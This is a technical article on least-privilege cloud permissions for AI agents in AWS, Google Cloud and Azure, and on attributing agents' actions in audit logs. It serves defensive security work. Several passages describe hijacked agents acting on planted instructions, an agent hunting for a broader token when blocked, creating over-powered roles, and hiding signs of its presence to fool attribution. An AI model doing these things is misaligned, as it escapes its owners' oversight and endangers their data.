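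Passwords are less safe in Parameter Store, an AWS service that holds settings for programs and can encrypt the sensitive ones. ReadOnlyAccess includes `ssm:Get*`, which covers reading these values. According to AWS's *Restricting access to Parameter Store parameters using IAM policies*, every IAM principal in the account may decrypt with the default encryption key. An agent with ReadOnlyAccess can therefore read a password in plain text if the team encrypted it with the default key. AWS advises against that key for teams that want to give people different levels of access.

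AWS intends the policy to be read-only, but it also allows `sts:GetSessionToken`, which returns temporary credentials, and `sqs:Receive*`, which fetches messages from a queue. Fetching a message temporarily hides it from other programs, so an agent that only looks at a queue of orders can delay those orders.

ViewOnlyAccess is a better starting point for an agent that needs an inventory. AWS says the policy lets its holder list resources and see basic information about them, but not read their contents.

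Google Cloud's Viewer role doesn't allow reading values from Secret Manager, but it usually allows reading stored files, because Google by default lets a project's viewers read the files in a new bucket. An administrator can remove that access from each bucket. Azure's Reader role is stricter about stored files. It also doesn't allow viewing a web app's settings, where developers often put connection strings, because Azure requires a separate `list` action for those. It does allow querying many monitoring logs, which sometimes contain secrets.

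A read-only role limits what a hijacked agent can damage. But if the role can read customer files, the agent could still send their contents elsewhere with another program in its shell. AWS suggests adding data perimeters, which are policies that allow access only to trusted resources and only from expected networks.

### One agent in three clouds

Suppose a team wants an agent to inspect a test environment and restart one machine that often hangs. The agent must not read secrets, delete anything or change permissions.

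On AWS, the team puts the test environment in its own account, because a policy can't limit `DescribeInstances` to some of an account's machines. The agent's role gets this policy:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["ec2:DescribeInstances", "ec2:DescribeInstanceStatus"],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ec2:RebootInstances",
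      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:eu-west-1:111122223333:instance/i-0123456789abcdef0"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "NotAction": [
        "ec2:DescribeInstances",
        "ec2:DescribeInstanceStatus",
        "ec2:RebootInstances"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

`NotAction` matches every action except those listed, so the last statement denies all other actions that IAM controls. The team doesn't have to name each way of deleting something, and the denial also covers deletion commands that AWS adds later. The agent can't restart any other machine because nothing allows it to.

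The equivalents in the other two clouds use ready-made roles for inspection and a custom role for the restart:

| Part of the set-up | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Test environment | its own project | its own resource group |
| Inspection | Compute Viewer on the project | Reader on the resource group |
| Restart | custom role with `compute.instances.reset`, on that machine | custom role with `Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/restart/action`, on that machine |
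| Extra protection | deny policy for secret reads, deletions and permission changes, where Google supports it | delete lock on the resource group |

The agent's principal has no other roles in either cloud. Five commands then give the same results everywhere:

| Aim | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the machines | `aws ec2 describe-instances` | `gcloud compute instances list` | `az vm list -g test` | works |
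| Restart the chosen machine | `aws ec2 reboot-instances` | `gcloud compute instances reset` | `az vm restart` | works |
| Read a stored password | `aws secretsmanager get-secret-value` | `gcloud secrets versions access` | `az keyvault secret show` | refused |
| Delete the machine | `aws ec2 terminate-instances` | `gcloud compute instances delete` | `az vm delete` | refused |
| Widen its own permissions | `aws iam attach-role-policy` | `gcloud projects add-iam-policy-binding` | `az role assignment create` | refused |

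The three set-ups would give different protection if somebody later granted the agent too much access by mistake. If a colleague attached AWS's administrator policy to the role, the denial would still block the last three commands. Google's deny policy would likewise still block the permissions it covers. If a colleague made the Azure principal a Contributor, the agent could then list storage account keys, though the lock would still prevent deletions and the Contributor role doesn't allow role assignments.

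On Google Cloud, the listing command also returns each machine's metadata, including any start-up script stored there, and such scripts sometimes contain passwords. Azure can return a machine's user data, a similar field, to anyone who can read the machine. AWS has a separate permission for reading user data, `ec2:DescribeInstanceAttribute`, so the policy names two `Describe` actions instead of allowing `ec2:Describe*`, which would include it.

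Restarting the machine also carries risks. Google's `reset` doesn't shut down the operating system cleanly, so programs can lose unsaved data. In all three clouds, the agent could restart the machine at a bad moment or repeatedly, since the permission doesn't limit how often it can do so. The worst a hijacked agent could do with this credential is keep one test machine out of service and reveal the inventory and settings of the test environment.

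### Assume the agent will use every permission

The first principle in AWS's 2026 advice on agents is to "assume all granted permissions could be used". An administrator can read an ordinary program's code to see which requests it makes, but an agent chooses its requests as it works, so its code shows which tools it has but not how it will use them. AWS therefore recommends asking, before granting a permission, both what the task requires and how much harm the agent could do outside that task.

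AWS gives several examples of how an agent's access could cause harm. An agent cleaning up temporary files could mistake production data for temporary data, and one looking for savings could conclude that a busy storage bucket is unused. Planted text could direct an agent to change a database it was only supposed to query, or an attacker could tamper with a component of an MCP server so that it copies data out with the agent's credential. The resulting requests would all pass the provider's permission check if the agent's role were broad enough.

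These are scenarios, not reported incidents, but the experiments give a good reason to plan for them. Models in LogJack differed greatly in how often they copied a planted command, so a team can't count on a rate it measured earlier if it changes models or an attacker finds better wording, while the credential's permissions stay the same until somebody edits them.

AWS's second principle concerns who enforces the choice of role. Developers who use a ready-made coding agent pick its credential themselves. AWS recommends creating separate roles for agents and putting permission boundaries on them, but those boundaries have no effect if a developer gives the agent her own role. A boundary on her own role would restrict her work as well as the agent's. SCPs cover the whole account, so they apply whichever role she picks, but they also restrict people as well as agents. The remaining principle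 is to set stricter rules for requests from agents, which works only where AWS can recognise those requests.

AWS applies similar reasoning to agents that serve many people. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* describes an example in which sales and finance staff ask the same agent about customers. The agent passes on information about the employee, and the database returns only the records for that employee's department. A salesperson who tricks the agent into asking for invoices still doesn't get them. For document collections, the example relies on a filter in the application, which is weaker. AWS recommends separate collections with their own IAM policies where the division must be strict.

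At its re:Invent conference in late 2026, AWS announced AWS IAM for Agents, which could make separate roles for agents more common. The service gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity and credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) describes the identities as a preview. Somebody still has to choose each agent's permissions, because a separate identity doesn't narrow them.

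### Failed tasks and policy upkeep

Narrow permissions also block legitimate steps that nobody foresaw. The agent in the worked example can restart the machine but can't find out why it hangs, because the AWS policy doesn't let it read logs. Even the broader ReadOnlyAccess policy doesn't include every read action for every service, according to AWS, which tells users who get "Access Denied" to identify the missing permission from the error and add it to a policy of their own.

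A person should make that decision, because an agent may look for another way to finish the task, as the PocketOS agent did when it searched for a token. A narrow role can therefore make any broader credential within the agent's reach more dangerous, since an agent blocked by its role may look for one.

AWS says that writing narrow policies takes time and expertise, and that a company also needs a process for staff to request more permissions. AWS's ready-made policies save this effort, but AWS says they don't grant least privilege. PowerUserAccess, its policy for developers, excludes most IAM actions but allows every action in IAM Identity Center. If a company's staff get their access to AWS accounts through that service, someone with PowerUserAccess could change who has access.

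AWS suggests that a team start with a ready-made policy, use IAM Access Analyzer to see which permissions the principal uses, and then generate a narrower policy from that record. This suits ordinary programs better than agents. An agent may later do the same job with a command that needs other permissions, and the new policy would block it. The record may also include permissions the agent used by mistake, which the new policy would grant unless somebody noticed.

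Ready-made policies also change without the customer doing anything. AWS created ReadOnlyAccess in February 2015, and by 21 July 2026 the policy had reached version 188, an average of about one new version every three weeks. An agent given the policy in January may be able to read several more services by December. A company can avoid this by making its own copy, but then has to add useful new permissions itself.

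Permissions tend to accumulate in custom policies as well, because developers add them when an agent gets a new tool and seldom remove old ones. AWS recommends labelling the roles meant for agents so that a security team can find them all, and reviewing those roles every quarter.

### Permissions that a coding agent writes

In September 2026, AWS began offering some new customers accounts in which coding agents set the permissions. Each account comes as a project, which includes settings for sharing it. Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* describes a trial by Micah Walter, a solutions architect at AWS. He pasted AWS's set-up text into his coding agent and asked for a web service that returned a new number on every request. The agent proposed designs, then built the service from a Lambda function, a database table and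 a public web address. The service was running a few minutes later, and Walter had not written any permission rules.

The function needed permission to use the table, and AWS's tools granted it automatically. This spares people a tedious job that they often do badly. For example, a developer who doesn't understand IAM may give a function access to every table in the account just to clear an error. An agent with good guidance could do better, but nobody has to look at the resulting permissions. Help Net Security advises whoever reviews the account later to check them and not assume that a person chose them. If the owner switches on AWS's features for larger organisations, the existing permissions remain in place.

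The agent's own credential is separate from the permissions it writes for an app. An agent that can create roles and attach any policy to them may be able to create a role more powerful than its own. The worked policy above prevents this, but it would also stop the agent from building Walter's service. An administrator can instead use a permission boundary, letting the agent create roles only if each has a specified boundary and denying it permission to alter or remove that boundary. The agent can then connect a function to a table but can't create an administrator. Help Net Security reports that AWS adds security controls to the new projects, but the report doesn't list them, so it isn't clear whether they include such a boundary.

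Separate projects limit the damage an agent can do, because each project has its own credentials for coding tools. In AWS's example, a project called Bookstore holds one application's database, computing resources and storage. An agent working on Bookstore can't delete another application's database unless somebody has also given it access to that project. Grigorev's agent didn't have this barrier because his websites shared one account. Paid projects also have a monthly spending limit, which starts at $20. AWS pauses a project that reaches its limit, so an agent that creates too many machines can't run up an unlimited bill, but the pause could take the application offline.

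AWS's *Simplify IAM policy creation with IAM Policy Autopilot* introduces an open-source MCP server that analyses an application's code and helps coding assistants generate a policy from it. A policy based on the requests in the code is easier to justify than one a model wrote from memory, but AWS calls the output a starting point for people to review and refine. A reviewer can compare the policy with the code, but still has to decide whether the code should be making those requests.

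## How each cloud tells an agent's actions from a person's

When an agent runs a cloud CLI with a developer's credential, the provider treats the agent's requests as the developer's. It can't restrict the agent without also restricting her, and its audit log doesn't show which of them acted.

Suppose a storage bucket disappears from an AWS account, and CloudTrail shows that a developer's role deleted it at 14:07. The developer doesn't remember deleting it, but her coding agent was running at the time. If she mistyped a name, the company may only need to restore the data. If the agent chose the wrong bucket, it could make the same mistake again, and the company may find out why from the agent's saved transcript.

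Many companies couldn't tell from the log alone whether an agent or a person took an action. AWS's guidance on agent identities describes several levels of maturity. At the lowest level, agents and people share some roles, and audit trails don't clearly separate their actions. At the next level, each agent has its own role.

### Which log fields can help

| Field in CloudTrail | What it contains | Who chooses the value |
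|---|---|---|
| Principal | the user or role whose credential signed the request | AWS |
| Network address | where the request came from | AWS |
| User agent | the sending program and its version | the sending program |
| Role session name | a label for one session of a role | usually the program that takes on the role |
| `invokedBy` | an AWS service that passed the request on | AWS |

The principal and the network address are the most reliable fields, but they are the same for a developer and an agent running on her laptop. The user agent field usually shows that `aws` sent the request, whichever of them ran the command. A program could add the agent's name to that field, but a missing name doesn't prove that a person typed the command.

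Timing is another clue. Forty requests in two seconds can't come from someone typing, but they could come from an ordinary script that the developer started.

### The mark on AWS's managed MCP servers

AWS marks requests from its managed MCP servers with two condition keys, which are pieces of information about a request that an IAM policy can check. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true if the request came through any managed AWS MCP server. `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the server's name, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`.

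This statement, from AWS, stops agents from deleting stored files or buckets through those servers:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["s3:DeleteObject", "s3:DeleteBucket"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "Bool": {"aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true"}
  }
}
```

Requests that didn't come through a managed server lack the key, so the statement doesn't affect them. If the developer's role otherwise lets her delete files, the results are:

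| Who deletes the file, and how | Marked? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, on the AWS website | no | allowed |
| Developer, with `aws s3 rm` | no | allowed |
| Agent, with `aws s3 rm` in the shell | no | allowed |
| Agent, through a self-run MCP server | no | allowed |
| Agent, through a managed MCP server | yes | denied |

The rule therefore protects the bucket from an agent only if the agent has no way to reach AWS except through the managed server. The mark is hard to fake because AWS adds it after the request leaves the user's computer.

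An administrator can put a similar statement in a service control policy to cover a whole organisation. If the statement's action is `*`, it blocks all use of AWS through the managed servers. AWS tells customers to check that a service supports the keys before using them in a resource control policy.

The second key is easier to misuse. An early AWS example policy was meant to make agents manage Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS) only through the MCP server for EKS. It denied every EKS action for which `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` was not equal to `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com`. But IAM treats a missing key as not equal, so the policy would also have blocked people who used EKS directly. AWS's later version adds a second condition, that `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true. The denial applies only when both conditions hold, so it doesn't block direct requests. A company that copied the first version should replace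 it.

CloudTrail records the MCP server's name in the user agent and network address fields as well as in `invokedBy`, so the record no longer shows which network the developer's computer was on.

These records may also be missing. AWS classes requests from the managed servers as data events, which CloudTrail doesn't log until the customer turns them on. AWS's wording suggests that the classification covers every request, but its sample record doesn't confirm this, because it is for reading a stored file, which is a data event anyway. If every request is covered, an agent could delete a virtual machine through the server without leaving the record that an ordinary deletion would. A company that relies on the mark for investigations should check this in advance with a harmless test.

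### Session tags for other servers and agents

Companies that run their own MCP servers or write their own agents can instead use session tags, which are labels a program attaches to a session when it assumes a role. In AWS's example, the server attaches the tag `AccessType` with the value `AI`, and a policy denies deletions to any session with that tag. People who use the same role without the tag can still delete files.

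The program that assumes the role sets the tags, so the customer has to trust that nobody has altered its code. The tags also don't help much with a ready-made coding agent, because the developer can't make the agent attach them to the commands it runs in her shell.

CloudTrail records the tags in the `AssumeRole` event, when the program takes on the role, not in every later request. An investigator who finds that a role session deleted a bucket has to trace the deletion back to that event. AWS suggests matching the two by session name, but this is less reliable if a server gives all its sessions the same name, as AWS's sample code would. The temporary access key ID appears in both records and is a more exact link.

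AWS has another label, the source identity, for the person behind a session. Administrators have been able to require one since April 2021, according to AWS's *Document history for IAM*. If five developers and their agents share a role, the source identity can show whose session deleted a bucket. It doesn't show whether the developer or her agent gave the command, unless the company gives the agent a different value.

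### Separate identities for hosted agents

An agent that runs on a company's servers under its own role raises the opposite problem, because the log shows the agent but may not show who asked it to act. In *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?*, Ellin (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to list storage buckets. CloudTrail records the request under a name like `agentcore-bot` and omits the user's identity. The article appeared on the blog of Teleport, which sells a product for this problem, but the problem will be familiar to anyone who has shared a service account.

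Several agents can also share one role. If a company's billing agent and support agent share a role and one of them deletes a table of invoices, the log shows only that role. A policy that stops the support agent from reading invoices would also stop the billing agent.

AWS IAM for Agents, which AWS previewed around 1 December 2026, distinguishes such agents by giving each its own identity, even if they have the same role. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* explains that AWS assigns these identities through attestation, in which the service that runs a program confirms which program it is. Access policies can refer to the identities, and CloudTrail can attribute each action to an individual agent. In the example, the company could let only the billing agent read invoices, and the log would show which of the two agents deleted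 the table.

The preview supports EKS and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's hosting service for agents. It doesn't appear to cover a coding agent on a laptop, since neither service runs it. The user controls the laptop, and nothing comparable to EKS can confirm the agent's identity there. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* makes the broader claim that agents will use their own identities instead of borrowing an employee's permissions. That is what AWS intends for the service, but the list of supported platforms is a better guide to what it does so far.

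AgentCore already had a form of workload identity. AWS's *Understanding agent identities* says that AgentCore automatically creates an identity for each agent it hosts, and that customers can manually create one for an agent they host themselves. But a manually created record doesn't prove which program on a laptop is sending a request, and an `aws` command there still uses whatever credential it finds.

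Outside companies can also supply an agent's identity. Agents that Anthropic hosts can sign in to AWS under their own names, called subjects, and the customer decides which subjects may use a role. The broadest rule admits every agent in the customer's organisation, but Anthropic recommends naming specific agents where possible. The customer has to look up an agent's subject in CloudTrail after its first sign-in, because Anthropic's console doesn't show it. The subject can change, for example when somebody deletes and recreates the Slack channel the agent works in. A rule that names the old subject then locks the agent out until somebody updates the rule.

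### Steele's demonstration on a laptop

*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) shows how a company could identify agents on its engineers' laptops. A program on the laptop detects the agent, an identity provider confirms the result, and a new AWS feature copies it into CloudTrail.

Coding agents are fairly easy to detect because they set environment variables that the programs they start can read. Claude Code sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, Codex sets `CODEX_THREAD_ID`, and Amp sets `AMP_THREAD_ID`. Each variable identifies the agent and the conversation it is working on.

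When an `aws` command runs, it calls Steele's program to get a credential (the seventh of the ten places where it looks). The program inherits the command's environment, so it can check whether one of these variables is set. It reports the result to the identity provider, which Steele wrote for the demonstration. The provider issues a signed token that contains the engineer's name, the agent, the agent's session and the laptop's serial number. AWS exchanges the token for temporary credentials for a role.

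The last step depends on trusted identity propagation, an AWS feature that passes on information about who is behind a role. A version launched in late 2026 can also carry extra details from the identity provider. In Steele's sample record, the role's session belongs to `aidan`, and a separate field shows the agent `amp` and its session ID. The command was `aws sts get-caller-identity`, so AWS records which agent ran a command even when it is only an identity check.

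Such a record would let the investigator of the missing bucket find the conversation in which the agent deleted it. Steele adds that a policy can use the same information to let an engineer read certain files but block her agent from reading them. This approach covers commands run in the shell, unlike the mark on AWS's managed MCP servers.

An agent could undermine the scheme by supplying a false answer or reusing the engineer's credential. To prevent false answers, Steele uses App Attest, a feature Apple added to macOS 27 that lets a server verify that a message came from an unaltered copy of an application. His program also keeps its private key in the Mac's Secure Enclave, a protected chip area, where other applications can't use it. To prevent reuse, the program encrypts stored credentials and ties each one to a role and to the result of the agent check, so an agent can't simply read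 the engineer's credential.

These measures protect the program's result but not the evidence behind it. If an agent removes the signs of its presence before running a command, even an unaltered program will report that a person ran it. Steele calls the detection best-effort and says that agents are generally not malicious and don't try to hide. He intends the scheme more for improving operations than for locking things down.

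That assumption is reasonable for an agent that deletes a bucket by mistake, but weaker for one following planted instructions, since the person who wrote them may want the record to point to the engineer. A company could still use the scheme to find out about accidents, as long as it doesn't treat a record without an agent's name as proof that the engineer acted.

The demonstration is also far from finished. Steele says AI generated all of the code and he hasn't reviewed it closely. It works on Macs, and he doesn't mention trying it with a team of engineers. AWS services may also differ in what they record. AWS says in its documentation of an older form of trusted identity propagation that not all services log the field that identifies the person behind a session. A company should test the services it cares about before depending on the newer form.

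### Google Cloud: denying MCP tools

Google Cloud can also treat MCP calls differently from other calls, by checking whether a principal may call the MCP tool at all. AWS instead checks its mark on an MCP call when the request reaches the target service, so a policy can deny one action, such as deleting a bucket.

Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes four attributes that a deny policy can check: whether the tool only reads data, which program is calling it, which Google service it belongs to, and its name. Google's example policy uses the first, `tool.isReadOnly`, to deny everyone the `mcp.tools.call` permission unless the tool is labelled read-only. A tool with no label is treated as able to make changes, so the policy blocks it until its makers label it read-only.

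This policy, like the read-only option in AWS's proxy, suits servers with many narrow tools. On Google's remote CLI server, it should block every use of `run_gcloud_command`, even to list machines.

The `request.auth.oauth.client_id` attribute contains the OAuth client ID under which the calling program signed in. An administrator could use it to block one coding agent but not another, even if the same developer uses both. The ID doesn't identify the conversation or the person who started it. Google supports this attribute only in deny policies, so an administrator can't use it to grant access to an approved agent.

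All four attributes apply only to `mcp.tools.call`, so an administrator can't combine them with another permission to write a rule such as "agents may not delete virtual machines". They have no effect on a `gcloud` command in the shell, because it doesn't call an MCP tool. They also can't control the MCP server for Resource Manager, the Google service that organises projects and folders.

For shell commands, a separate service account is the better way to recognise an agent on Google Cloud. If the agent's commands impersonate a service account that people don't use, a deny policy can name that account, and the audit log can show both the account and the person whose sign-in requested the impersonation. If the agent uses the person's own account, the log shows only that person. The log also stores the user agent in a field called `callerSuppliedUserAgent`, but the caller sets this value, so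 it may be false. Google leaves most logging of reads off by default, so a listing command may not appear in the log.

### Azure: the application and the agent identity

Azure's Activity Log uses the access token sent with each request to record who made a change. The token also identifies the application that obtained it, so an investigator can usually tell whether someone deleted a virtual machine with `az` or on Azure's website. But every user of `az` signs in through the same application, so the record looks the same whether a developer or her agent ran `az vm delete`.

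The Azure Activity Log records changes and actions on resources, but not ordinary reads such as `az vm list`. It does record a request for a storage account's keys, which counts as an action. Separate logs, which the customer has to turn on, record when files inside a storage account are read or deleted.

Microsoft identifies agents through Entra Agent ID, part of the service that handles Azure sign-ins. It gives an agent its own identity in the organisation's directory. Administrators can assign Azure roles to that identity and set conditions on its sign-in. When the agent signs in with that identity, Azure's logs can show its actions separately from those of the people it works for.

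This identity helps only if the agent uses it. If a coding agent runs `az` on a laptop where the developer has already signed in, the tool sends her token and the Activity Log records her as the caller, even if the agent is registered in the directory. The same applies to calls that a local Azure MCP server makes with her sign-in, and to `az` commands that the server generates for the agent to run.

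Azure also has no direct counterpart to AWS's MCP mark for restricting these requests. Some Azure role assignments accept conditions, but these mostly concern stored data and who can grant roles, not whether a request came from an agent. A company that wants tighter limits on its agents has to give them a separate identity with fewer roles.

### The three clouds compared

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
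|---|---|---|---|
| Can a rule single out an agent that uses a developer's credential in the shell? | not normally, but a set-up like Steele's can | no | no |
| Can a rule single out calls through the provider's MCP server? | yes, action by action, on managed servers | yes, tool by tool, on remote servers | not by an MCP mark |
| Can a rule single out an agent with its own identity? | yes | yes | yes, through its roles and sign-in conditions |
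| Whom does the log show when an agent uses a developer's credential in the shell? | the developer | the developer | the developer |
| What can reveal the agent? | the MCP server's name, session tags, a workload identity, or details from an identity provider | a separate service account | a separate agent identity |

AWS gives customers the most ways to recognise an agent, and only AWS has a demonstrated method for recognising commands an agent runs on a laptop. But that method requires a company to build and run its own identity provider. For most teams, giving each agent a separate identity is more practical in any of the three clouds, provided the agent can't reach the developer's sign-in. A separate identity helps teams restrict and investigate an agent, whether it uses an MCP server or a shell.

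Separate identities need upkeep, though. ITPro cites a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in identities that don't belong to people, including those of ordinary programs as well as agents. If a team stops using an agent but doesn't remove its identity, anyone who finds the agent's credentials can still use them.

A log also can't always show who was responsible. If an agent writes a script on Monday and the developer runs it on Tuesday without reading it, all three providers will correctly record that she ran it. To find out why the script deleted a bucket, an investigator would need the transcript of Monday's agent session and the file's history.
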